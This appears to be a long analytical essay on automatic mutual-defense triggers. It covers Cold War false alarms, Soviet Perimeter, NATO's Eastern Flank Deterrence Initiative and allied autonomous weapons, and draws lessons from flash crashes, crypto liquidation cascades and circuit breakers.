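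In June 1980 a computer chip that cost less than a dollar began inserting false numbers into warning messages, though the sensors had detected no missiles. Displays showed two incoming missiles, then about two hundred, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense for a real attack.

In both cases, people resolved the alarm through checks that didn't rely on the computer that had raised it, much as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. An automatic trigger could make some of the same checks, probably faster. But its designers would have to anticipate which part might fail, and few people would have written a rule for a training tape running on live equipment.

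The absence of a mistaken launch is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the chance of a disaster had been 31 percent a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of going eight years without one. No mistaken launch has happened since, which makes a figure that high implausible. But this record comes from a system in which a false alarm had to get past several groups of people before anyone could fire.

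### Perimeter and MonsterMind

The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, the "dead hand" system that entered service in 1985. It was meant to help the country retaliate if a nuclear strike killed its leaders. Most public knowledge of it comes from retired Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on it.

By his account, the leadership first had to activate the system in a crisis. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while the system checked whether it could still reach the military command. If there had been explosions and nobody answered, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the remaining nuclear missiles.

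Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but Yarynich said that the leadership rejected it and left the last step to a person. Other accounts describe a system that could act without the officers, and outsiders cannot determine which is correct. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, though it may have changed since the 1980s.

Perimeter was also meant to let Soviet leaders wait out an uncertain warning. If they trusted the system, they no longer had to launch at once to be sure of retaliating. Some automation can therefore give leaders more time to decide. However, the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which limited its value as a deterrent.

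MonsterMind, the American program for automatic cyber defense, is even less well documented. Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, told *Wired* in 2014 that its algorithms would look for the patterns of foreign attacks in internet traffic entering the United States. He feared the program might also launch counterattacks.

He pointed out that attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries. An attacker in China could make an attack look Russian, and an automatic counterattack might then hit a Russian hospital. Nobody outside the government knows whether the agency finished MonsterMind or gave it the ability to retaliate, so it has no public error rate. The program does show that officials at least considered automatic action in a field where it is especially difficult to identify the attacker.

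### NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative

None of these systems acted for an ally under a standing rule. The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative is the closest thing to a cross-border automatic trigger that an alliance has publicly described. The US Army's European command and NATO's land command are developing it to stop a Russian invasion near the border, using linked sensors, drones, ground robots and long-range weapons from Finland to Romania.

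Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, who led the work on the concept, explains the reasoning in Manea's *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (2026). He expects that Russia would try to seize some allied territory before NATO could decide how to respond, then use nuclear threats to keep it. NATO used to rely more on threatening to punish Russia afterward. The new plan is to prevent Russia from taking the land, because the war in Ukraine has shown how hard it is to win land back.

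The design has three layers and covers a zone where machines would do most of the early fighting. In the first layer, sensors on the ground and in the air detect and track Russian forces. In the second, cheap attack drones disrupt them. In the third, long-range weapons destroy what remains. Rosenberg says the purpose is to wear down a larger attacking force before NATO has to risk its soldiers.

A data network connects the layers and the countries. The Next Web's *NATO is building an AI ‘Kill Web’ to stop a Russian attack*, which draws on leaked documents, describes how the network would respond to a column of Russian armor. A drone spots the column, and software compares the sighting with satellite images, radar and ground sensors. A commander then chooses a weapon based on its range and the target's value. If one part of the network fails, another takes over.

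The software would combine evidence from several countries, which could catch errors like those of 1979 and 1980 unless the allies all rely on the same processed data.

The initiative is relevant to mutual defense because the weapon need not belong to the country that detects the target. Brigadier General Chris Gent of NATO's land command said that sensors should "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries" (Ruitenberg, 2026, *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’*). An effector is whatever acts on the target, such as a missile or a jammer. In Rosenberg's more cautious description, each country keeps its data in its own cloud, and a country that detects a threat passes the information to another, which can engage the target "if necessary".

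If a Lithuanian radar warns a Polish officer, who then decides whether to fire, the allies have only sped up their communication. They have an automatic trigger, at least for that kind of target, if the radar's report itself makes the Polish launcher fire. The same cables and software could support either arrangement.

### How far the network has come

The network already carries live data, but it does not yet defend the whole border. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that engineers at a test in Germany in June 2026 sent Lithuanian radar data to the kind of devices Finnish platoon leaders would use. By the end of that week, six countries had joined the United States on the network. The new design connects every system through one common point, replacing the separate links that each pair of systems needed before.

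American and Estonian forces have also tried to add experimental counter-drone sensors and weapons to their operational networks, in an exercise called Digital Shield. One of its planners described the approach as moving fast, breaking things and fixing them fast. The forces repeat the exercise every 90 days, according to Garcia (2026) in *US, Estonian forces strengthen counter-drone capabilities at Digital Shield 2026*.

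That pace suits a contest with enemy drone makers, but it makes reliability hard to prove. In the earlier worked model, each of the 32 systems needed a false trigger rate below about 0.13 percent a year. To show this with 95 percent confidence from experience alone, the allies would need roughly 2,300 system-years without a false trigger, or 72 years with 32 systems. A substantial software update would partly restart the count, and Rosenberg wants updates to take weeks. Simulations could supply more experience, but mainly of failures their designers had thought of.

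Adamowski (2026), in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*, reports that the nearest goal in December 2026 was an initial ability to counter drones in 2027. Teige (2026), in *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense*, adds that developers had completed a milestone for the common platform and that Latvia was one of eight countries due to connect first. Officials gave no date for individual Latvian sites. In January the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* had reported a more ambitious aim of making the automated border zone operational by the end of 2027.

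### What human responsibility means

In AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026), General Thomas Lowin, NATO's deputy chief of staff for operations, says that sensors would activate drones, robots and automatic air defenses. He says that any decision to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility".

Responsibility is a looser standard than approval. A commander who authorizes a drone fleet in the morning to attack tanks in a certain area is responsible for what it does that afternoon, even without seeing any of the targets. Major Ben Schiff, the data network's product manager, says in TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* that people decide what the drones do but do not need to fly them, because the army does not have a million pilots. According to the article, a human operator has the final say on each strike.

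Gent's remarks suggest that the question is less settled. He told Ruitenberg that one remaining hurdle is that NATO countries differ in the permissions they give autonomous sensors to fire effectors. If every country required a person to approve every shot, this hurdle would hardly exist. Rosenberg lists "autonomy authorities" among the gaps still to close and calls these gaps solvable engineering and policy problems. The most likely reading is that people will approve strikes on soldiers, while some countries allow automatic fire at drones and missiles.

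The initiative provides much of what an automatic mutual-defense trigger would need, including shared sensing and weapons that can act for another country, but not the authority to enter a war without a new decision. Adding that authority would require little new hardware, so the main barrier would be political. A government could move toward it gradually, first allowing automatic fire at drones, then at uncrewed vehicles, and later at the launchers behind them.

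Even without automatic entry, Russia might misread the network. According to a description published by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group, the uncrewed zone could expand eastward before a crisis "as authorities change", which could mean within allied territory or across the border. The description also calls the initiative a proving ground for offensive operations. The leaked documents sum up the concept with the slogan "See first. Decide first. Strike first." NATO may mean only that it wants to win the opening exchange after an invasion begins, but a Russian planner could reasonably prepare for worse.

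### Different countries, different permissions

NATO countries disagree about when a weapon may fire at an intruder. One may accept radar readings as enough evidence, while another requires someone to see the object first (Euronews, 2025). By October 2025, six European allies had declared that they would use force to defend their airspace, and Lithuania had authorized its forces to shoot down drones in peacetime (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025).

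A drone might fly over a country that requires visual confirmation before firing, when the only launcher in range belongs to a neighbor that accepts radar alone. Under the stricter rule, the drone may get through while a pilot goes to look. Under the looser rule, the neighbor fires over the first country when that country's own forces legally could not. Someone has to choose between these rules before the drone arrives, because software cannot negotiate an exception during a flight of a few minutes.

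The legal status of the weapon is also uncertain. In Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, US Air Force staff pose as open research questions what determines the nationality of an autonomous system and how a coalition should handle different national rules. If a Lithuanian sensor, American software and a Polish missile destroy a Russian vehicle, Russia might hold all three countries responsible, whatever their lawyers conclude.

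The allies have begun to loosen some restrictions for human commanders. DroneXL (2026), summarizing a report by Politico, described a plan to let NATO's top commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, move air defenses and set their readiness without formal approval from each member government. Diplomats expected leaders to approve it at a summit in July. By September, the senior US Air Force officer in Europe was implementing a new NATO air-defense plan, according to Altman (2026).

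This plan gives more authority to a general, not a machine, but it shows how repeated incursions can create pressure to delegate. National restrictions had frustrated NATO commanders for years in Afghanistan, but the drones over Poland and Romania made the delays harder to defend. Any government that later objected to automatic fire would also be accused of slowing the response.

The evidence may not fully justify this pressure. NATO officials told Euronews that national restrictions had caused no problem during the drone incursion into Poland in September 2025. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Dutch F-35s under NATO command shot down several of the drones. Advance permission and trained people were enough for this kind of incident.

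### The case for speed

Commanders have good reasons to want more automation. Colonel Tom Noble, an American air-defense officer, cites drone swarms and mass missile attacks as reasons to reconsider who has the authority to fire (Watkins 2026, *U.S. Army air defenders in Europe talk the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*). According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, the time between detection and strike on the eastern flank can be as little as three to five minutes.

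On 29 May 2026, a Russian attack drone hit an apartment block in Galați, Romania, and hurt two people. It had spent about four minutes in Romanian airspace, according to DroneXL. That is enough time to shoot down a drone if a battery is in range and the crew already has permission, but probably not if the crew has to call a minister first.

The number of drones in an attack adds to the problem. Russia launched 232 at Ukraine that night. If the same number reached one NATO sector over an hour and each decision took one minute, four officers could keep up. If they arrived within ten minutes, the sector would need 24 officers working without a pause or a mistake. Firing automatically at uncrewed targets may then be safer than having exhausted people approve whatever appears on their screens.

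Speed could help keep a war local. If drones stop an invasion in its first hours, distant allies have less reason to enter and Russia has no captured land to bargain with. The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative could also replace reliance on a tripwire, a small force whose deaths would commit its government to fight. Blanco (2026), in *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*, reports that the American V Corps considers such forces no longer sufficient. A defense that can hold the border depends less on other countries' promises to join a larger war later.

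Faster machines can also leave people more time. Major Matt Blubaugh, a US Army spokesman, told The Next Web that the initiative should give commanders "more time and decision advantage". If software identifies an attack in one minute instead of five, a commander with a ten-minute deadline has nine minutes to think instead of five. The commander loses those extra minutes if the army shortens the deadline because the software is faster.

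These arguments are strongest for intercepting weapons and for fighting an invasion already under way. They do not justify equally fast retaliation. Romania had minutes to stop the drone at Galați but days to choose its response, which was to expel a Russian consul and close his consulate. If a rule had treated any Russian drone that injures people as an armed attack, it could have triggered military strikes over a drone that may have strayed from an attack on Ukraine.

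Attribution would have been even riskier in the Baltic region, where a Ukrainian drone hit an empty fuel depot that spring and a senior Latvian official resigned over it. A trigger set to treat every explosive drone from the east as Russian would have misidentified the country responsible. In Scandinavia, authorities acknowledged that several reported drones were ordinary aircraft.

### Shared control and entrapment

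The navies of Australia, Britain and the United States have also shown, under the AUKUS security partnership, that they can control one another's autonomous craft. In February 2026, more than 200 people from the three countries tested about 30 autonomous systems off Australia's east coast and carried out a live strike with a one-way attack weapon.

In *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026), the independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that cooperation between allies with autonomous weapons creates "entrapment at machine speed". Each ally programs its machines with its own rules for when to fire, when to ask a person and when to stop. If a machine belonging to an ally under American protection fires, the United States may face an escalation it did not choose, before the promised consultation can take place.

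An Australian craft following Australian rules might fire on a Chinese vessel while sailing with American ships. China might then strike back at the whole group, because its commanders could not easily tell whose rules had caused the shot. The United States would then be fighting without having decided to support Australia. If an American operator had been controlling the Australian craft, even the allies might disagree about which of them had fired first.

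Oktenli cites no case in which this has happened. Even after a machine fired, the American government could still call the engagement a mistake, order its ships away and speak to China. It would have fewer options if its ships had automatic defenses and were already under fire. His argument is therefore more convincing for mixed formations at close range, where one ally's action immediately endangers another's forces, than for allies whose forces are far apart.

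He also warns that mismatched rules encourage enemies to probe the alliance. An enemy can send similar drones toward two allies and learn, without starting a war, which one fires. It can direct later provocations at the more hesitant country. That country might then loosen its rules, and the probing would have helped make the alliance's responses more automatic. Oktenli proposes that allies make their rules compatible and understandable to one another.

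NATO's planned network would reduce the technical part of this problem but not the political part. In *US Army officials want unique 'data backbone' to power NATO eastern defense*, Adamowski (2026) reports that American commanders say the network would let allies share data freely while keeping control of their own operations. That control protects a government from an ally's orders, but it may not protect it from the consequences if its radar data guides an ally's missile and the enemy treats both countries as attackers.

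So far, allied air defenses have used force without spreading a war. During the Iran war, NATO systems intercepted Iranian ballistic missiles over Turkey four times in March 2026. Iran denied that it had aimed at Turkey. NATO sent another Patriot battery, and Turkey moved six fighters to Northern Cyprus. Like the Dutch jets over Poland, the NATO systems destroyed weapons over allied territory and did not strike the attacker's forces. People also decided what to do next. Iran was already fighting the United States and Israel and had little reason to make another enemy.

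During the Digital Shield exercise, Estonian troops launched target drones and other participants simulated attacks and cyber disruptions. Such exercises can reveal a broken data link or a weapon that misses, but they do not yet include a rival alliance with its own automated rules.

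## What automated markets show about crashes and trading halts

In financial markets, unlike in military exercises, programs with competing owners react to one another every day with real money at stake. Exchanges record the orders, so researchers can reconstruct a crash second by second. Trading programs resemble automatic mutual-defense triggers because both follow rules that people wrote in advance and respond to events that other programs have caused. Exchanges have also spent decades experimenting with ways to stop trading programs.

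### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company left the selling to a program. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later reported that the program was set to target sales of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

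The first buyers included high-frequency firms, whose computers trade many times a second, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the falling futures and sold the matching stocks, which carried the decline into the stock market. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the regulators' account at length.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
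|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:32–2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, while prices fall rapidly |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than before |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers are bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses futures trading |
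| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and futures prices stabilize |
| 2:40–3:00 | In more than 300 stocks and funds, over 20,000 trades go through at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | Futures prices are almost back to where they were before the fall |

In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

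The 9 percent rule was flawed because it made the program sell more as volume rose. High volume usually means that a market can absorb more selling, but much of that afternoon's volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts around. Suppose, for illustration, that traders resell each contract five times. One sale by the program then adds six contracts to the volume, and the program sells another 0.54 contracts (9 percent of six) in the next minute. In terms of the earlier alliance model, R is 0.54, and the loop slightly more than doubles the original selling. With eleven resales, R would be above 1, and the program's own sales would make it sell faster and faster until it had sold everything.

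Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the futures market, triggered the five-second pause. It stops trading when a run of automatic orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant 6 index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could submit, change and cancel orders, but the exchange didn't execute any. It then reopened trading with an auction, as it does every morning. The pause gave other programs time to place new bids, though it was too short for a person to study the market.

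Prices might have recovered without the pause. But CME Group, which had an interest in praising its own software, pointed out that futures and stocks had fallen almost in step until the pause, after which futures stopped falling while stocks continued to drop. The stock market had no such mechanism, and many small investors had left standing orders to sell if prices dropped, which went through when hardly any buyers were left. Because the two markets are so closely linked, the contrast is good evidence that the pause helped, but only in CME's own market.

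### Whether fast traders caused the fall

Kirilenko and his co-authors had records for more than 15,000 accounts over the four days ending on 6 May, the day of the crash. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, and classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. Those 16 made up about 34 percent of trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29 percent on the day itself.

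They then compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in price. The relationship was essentially the same during the fall as on the days before it, but it changed for slower market makers. The fast traders had not started the crash. They also could not have absorbed the selling, because their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, while long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy.

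High-frequency traders probably made the fall worse near the end. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought minutes earlier, as prices dropped sharply. They normally sold just ahead of a fall. On ordinary days they made about 34 percent of the sales that accepted a waiting buyer's price, but 55 percent of those made just before the price moved down a step. Kirilenko and colleagues present these patterns as correlations, not proof of cause. The role of the mutual fund's program is also disputed. Other researchers cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that half of the program's orders set a minimum price, which makes it look less reckless than regulators described.

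The fast traders behaved normally during the crash, which is worrying for defense triggers. An inspector who had tested each trading program the day before would have had no reason to switch any of them off. The danger came from running the programs together on an afternoon when few other people wanted to buy. Allies could likewise certify every trigger separately without learning how the triggers behave as a group.

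Deception may have contributed too. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with 22 criminal counts. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the charges included placing thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel, just before the crash. Fake orders mislead programs that use the list of waiting orders to predict prices. An enemy could similarly use decoy drones to try to set off or suppress a defense trigger.

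### Forced sales in October 2025

Most trading programs can stop trading when conditions look bad, but a defense trigger is not supposed to have that option. The forced closing of positions on cryptocurrency exchanges is more like a defense trigger.

These exchanges sell perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader might put up $1,000 to hold a position worth $10,000. A 10 percent fall in the price would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange's software liquidates the position, closing it before losses exceed that amount. If the exchange still cannot cover the losses, it may turn to auto-deleveraging, which closes other traders' profitable positions. Tarun Chitra's *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes it as a last resort that spreads losses among traders with profitable positions under a rule the exchange has published in advance.

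Exchanges commit to such rules for much the same reason that allies might want an automatic trigger. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that an exchange often cannot recover money later from customers who hold their own crypto assets, so it has to act at the moment of the loss. A trader who opens a position has in effect delegated the decision to close it to the exchange.

On 10 October 2025, at 4:50 p.m. in New York, President Donald Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese imports. Traditional markets had closed for the day, White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* notes, but crypto exchanges never close. Over that day and the next, they liquidated more than $19 billion in positions, including $3.21 billion in a single minute at 5:15 p.m., according to CoinGecko. The law-firm newsletter SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* counts at least 1.6 million liquidated accounts.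 Owners had the right to add money or close their positions themselves, but FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that exchanges could close positions before owners had time to react, and that frozen screens kept some owners from intervening at all.

In principle, one such closure can cause another. A forced sale lowers the price, which pushes another account over its limit, and the exchange sells that position too. On Binance, one of the largest exchanges, a faulty measurement made this worse. Many customers had deposited USDe, a coin designed to stay near one dollar, as security for their positions. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* reports that Binance valued the coin by its price on Binance, where buyers were disappearing, although holders could still redeem it normally elsewhere. The lower valuation pushed thousands of accounts over their limits and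 set off a new wave of forced sales. This was close to a false trigger, and the misleading price came partly from the exchange's own forced sales. Binance later paid $283 million to customers whose deposits it had marked down unfairly.

### How much each closure triggered the next

The most careful measurement of the chain reaction uses data from a different exchange, Hyperliquid, which publishes every forced sale. In *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) estimated how much each dollar of forced selling lowered the price, and how many dollars of further forced selling each unit of price decline triggered. The product of the two is equivalent to R in the alliance model, with dollars in place of countries.

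R was surprisingly low, at about 0.03 on the day before the crash and only about 0.2 in the worst half hour. At 0.2, every $100 of forced selling leads to another $20, then $4, and so on, for a total of $125. The crash on this exchange was still extremely fast, with 88 percent of the forced selling taking place within 30 minutes, but there was little chain reaction. A large fall in price crossed many accounts' limits at almost the same time, and most of those accounts would have failed even if no other account had.

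The true figure may well have been higher. Garcia Seuma checks the estimate by comparing the $644 million of forced sales in the first half hour with the $733 million sold by the following midday. That comparison treats all sales in the first half hour as part of the original shock, so it misses any chain reaction within those 30 minutes. The exchange also had a backstop fund, which takes over failing positions instead of selling them on the open market. The fund absorbed 63 percent of the forced selling, and $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. Without it, R would probably have been higher. Hyperliquid closed further positions by auto-deleveraging, about $2.05 billion that day according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), and this affected many accounts in one five-minute window.

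The biggest gap in the measurement of 0.2 is that it counts only forced sales on Hyperliquid that set off more sales there, and leaves out the effect of other exchanges. Prices on different exchanges move together, so forced sales on Binance would also have lowered prices on Hyperliquid and set off sales there. An alliance that tested only its own triggers would likewise miss the loop in which its actions provoke an enemy response that sets off more of its triggers.

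Even so, the low figure shows that escalation does not have to spread from one ally to the next, as it is commonly pictured. One event can set off many triggers at once, as the shared satellite feed did in the earlier model, without any ally's entry causing another's. Adding delays between one ally's entry and the next would do little to prevent this. Allies would have to give their triggers different conditions or different sources of information, or require a person to approve any response that involves several countries.

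Garcia Seuma also looked for warning signs in seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025. Neither the amount of borrowed money in the market, the shortage of standing orders, nor the product of the two predicted how severe a crash would be. In six of the seven, the prices of different coins suddenly began to move almost together, so a portfolio spread across 30 coins would have behaved like a single coin. Estimates of how independently triggers fail could likewise be wrong if they come from quiet years, because the triggers might fail together in a crisis.

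### What exchanges learned from halting trade

After the 2010 crash, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers for single stocks. If a stock in the S&P 500 rose or fell 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for another five. A presentation by Moise (2023) lists the problems with this rule, which were too many halts in large stocks, halts set off by one erroneous trade, and badly run auctions when trading resumed. Starting in 2013, the exchanges replaced the rule with "limit up-limit down", which the SEC approved in 2012, according to its bulletin *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. The newer rule blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses a stock only if its price stays at the edge of the band. A bad order can therefore be blocked without stopping all trading in the stock.

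That system had its hardest early test on 24 August 2015, when fears about the Chinese economy caused heavy selling. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times that day. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like stocks but take their value from the stocks the fund owns. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* quotes an estimate of 85 percent.

Part of the cause was another safety measure, the New York Stock Exchange's decision to delay the opening of many stocks to prevent a disorderly start. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the funds had begun trading while nearly half of the stocks they owned had not. Without current prices for those stocks, traders could not work out what the funds were worth, so they offered very little for them, and the falling prices set off halt after halt. The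 delays can't be the whole explanation, since a large fund of Nasdaq stocks also swung wildly and those stocks open on a different exchange. But The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the SEC also concluded that opening procedures and trading rules had made matters worse.

China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market in January 2016, after a turbulent year. A 5 percent fall paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. Falling prices triggered it on two of its first four days, 4 and 7 January. On 7 January, the market passed both limits within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then abolished the breaker. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to calm the market, made prices slower to reflect the news, and added to speculation.

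The American market-wide circuit breaker has a better reputation. Exchanges adopted it in 1988, after the 1987 crash, and had used it on only one day before 2020. Under the current rules, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13 percent fall stops it for another 15, and a 20 percent fall ends the day. In 2020, fear of Covid-19 set off the first level four times in ten days.

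| Date in 2020 | Halt begins | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous trading day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6 percent |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5 percent |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12 percent |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2 percent |

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report* (2021) concludes that the halts worked as intended and seem to have calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges wrote the report with advice from large trading firms, so they were judging their own system. The SEC made the rules permanent in March 2022. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, was less convinced, telling Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the data from March 2020 showed no obvious signs of the market malfunctioning as it neared the threshold. Prices were falling because a pandemic was spreading, and the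 market might have managed without the halts.

On three of the four days, the index closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. The halts may still have helped, since nobody knows how the market would have behaved without them. In May 2010, by contrast, a five-second halt was enough to turn prices around. There was little bad news to justify that fall, and buyers returned once they had a moment to place orders. The reasons for selling in March 2020 were still there when the 15-minute halts ended.

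Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that suspending trade in a stock may not improve trading in that stock afterward, but that in falling markets it helped stop trouble from spreading to other stocks. Together with the events of August 2015, this suggests that a local pause can contain a problem if the rest of the system does not depend on the part that has stopped.

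### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker can cause the sell-off it is meant to prevent. If traders expect a halt, some will sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes the price toward the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Suppose selling immediately costs an investor $1 a share, while being unable to sell during a halt would cost $20. The investor should wait as long as the chance of a halt is below 5 percent. At 6 percent, selling immediately is cheaper. That sale lowers the price a little and raises the chance of a halt, perhaps to 7 percent, so another investor who was willing to wait at 6 percent sells too. Each investor is acting sensibly, and none of them needs to have heard bad news about the companies they own shares in.

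*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors cannot adjust their holdings to news during a halt, which makes shares riskier to hold. As the price nears the threshold that triggers a halt, investors want to own fewer shares, so the price has to fall until someone buys the rest. Closer to the threshold, prices swing more, large falls become more likely than large rises, and the chance of a halt grows faster and faster. In an earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), having a breaker makes the market more likely to reach the price that triggers it.

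Chen and his co-authors tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the market got closer, trading volume and volatility rose and sharp falls became more common, with volatility increasing most steeply near the threshold. These results match the model's prediction, but the pull of a breaker is hard to separate from ordinary panic because a market close to a threshold has already fallen a long way.

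Evidence from China supports this. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that reached their individual price ceilings during the market's collapse. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings became six times stronger when the whole market was within 3 percent of a halt. The first American halt, on 27 October 1997, also fits the pattern. Trading stopped after the Dow had fallen 350 points. When it resumed half an hour later, prices fell rapidly to the next threshold, at 550 points.

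The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade association, found the opposite of a magnet effect in the halts of March 2020. Traders tended to hold back just before the halts, and prices afterward were steadier and more informative. But three of those halts are a poor test because they came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush. On 16 March the market was open for one second. Only the 18 March halt came after prices had slid for two hours to the threshold. The magnet effect is plausible and fairly well supported, but its strength probably depends on how long traders can watch a halt approaching and how much they fear being locked in.

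The threshold can be part of the problem. Chen advises against setting it close to the size of normal price movements, which may be what went wrong in China, and against relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that a halt tied to volatility instead of a fixed price reduces the magnet effect. A deeper problem, according to *Circuit breakers and market runs*, is that the authorities often cannot tell people who need to sell now from those selling only because they fear being shut out later. A good breaker would stop only the second group.

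A halt can also be alarming in itself. In a study of E-mini futures, Winkelmann (2025) found that interruptions to trading acted as additional news. Prices took longer to reach their new level and then systematically overshot it.

Generals have at least as much reason to act before a ceasefire as investors have to trade before a halt. If a ceasefire will leave each army holding the ground it has, a general who expects one has a reason to attack before it begins. The incentive could be much stronger than in any market, because investors can expect to trade again in 15 minutes, whereas a ceasefire line may last for decades.

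### Where the comparison with war fails

CME could stop all E-mini trading because every trade passed through its computers, but no operator can stop both sides of a war. Even in finance, one operator controls only part of the market. In 2010, stocks kept falling while futures recovered, and in October 2025 no one could pause all the crypto exchanges together. Members of an alliance could agree to let one command suspend their triggers, much as an exchange can halt its own trading, but the enemy's systems would keep running and might attack during the pause.

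Exchanges can also undo much of the damage. After the 2010 crash, they canceled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. Binance's payments in 2025 had a similar effect. A government can pay compensation for a mistaken strike, but it cannot bring back the dead, and the other side may retaliate before anyone establishes that the strike was a mistake. The same error rate is therefore far less acceptable in a defense trigger than in a trading program.

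People who trade against each other still need a market that others trust, so competing American exchanges accept common halts and test them together four times a year. Wartime enemies, by contrast, benefit from each other's confusion. This difference is one of degree. Markets have saboteurs too, as the charges against Sarao suggest, and enemies normally share an interest in avoiding a war that would ruin both. But nobody can expel a hostile state from a conflict the way an exchange can expel a member who breaks the rules.

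The main weakness in comparing market crashes to military escalation is that prices rebound. A very low price attracts buyers, so a crash without a real cause tends to correct itself, and in 2010 futures recovered most of their losses in 23 minutes. Destruction doesn't attract peacemakers in the same way, and it usually produces demands for revenge. A less comforting comparison is October 2025, when the value of open contracts on Hyperliquid fell by 45 to 70 percent, which left far fewer positions to liquidate, much as an escalation cascade can run out of allies to draw in.

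### What still applies to alliances

A pause is most useful when a trigger has fired by mistake, because it gives people time to check wreckage, flight records and phone calls, which can all show that no attack took place. If tanks are crossing a border, the reason for fighting will still be there when the pause ends, and the attacker will have gained ground. A pause therefore requires a way to tell a false alarm from an invasion, which is the same attribution problem as deciding whether to trigger a response.

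A pause has to be long enough for the people who are supposed to restore calm to act. CME's five-second pause worked in 2010 because the missing buyers were mostly programs or people who could use them. In a crisis between alliances, ministers and diplomats would have to restore calm, and they may need hours to establish the basic facts. CME's practice of blocking trades while letting traders send and cancel orders is still a useful model, because officials could not make good use of the extra time if the pause also cut off communication.

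Restarting needs as much preparation as stopping. While preparing a joint test in 2019, the American exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening the morning after a full-day closure. They agreed on a common procedure only in March 2020, 32 years after they first adopted market-wide halts, even though they were on friendly terms and had the same regulator. Two hostile alliances that had never discussed how to restart could easily misread each other, for example if one side switched its sensors and launchers back on an hour before the other expected it.

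Hyperliquid's backstop suggests that the ability to absorb a shock can matter as much as the ability to pause. The exchange took over most of the failing positions, which kept them from pushing down the price and endangering other accounts. Air defenses similarly absorb an attack when they destroy a missile without striking the country that fired it. But both funds and interceptors can run out, and on 10 October the exchange still had to close the positions of traders who had bet correctly.

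## Experiments with human players and with language models

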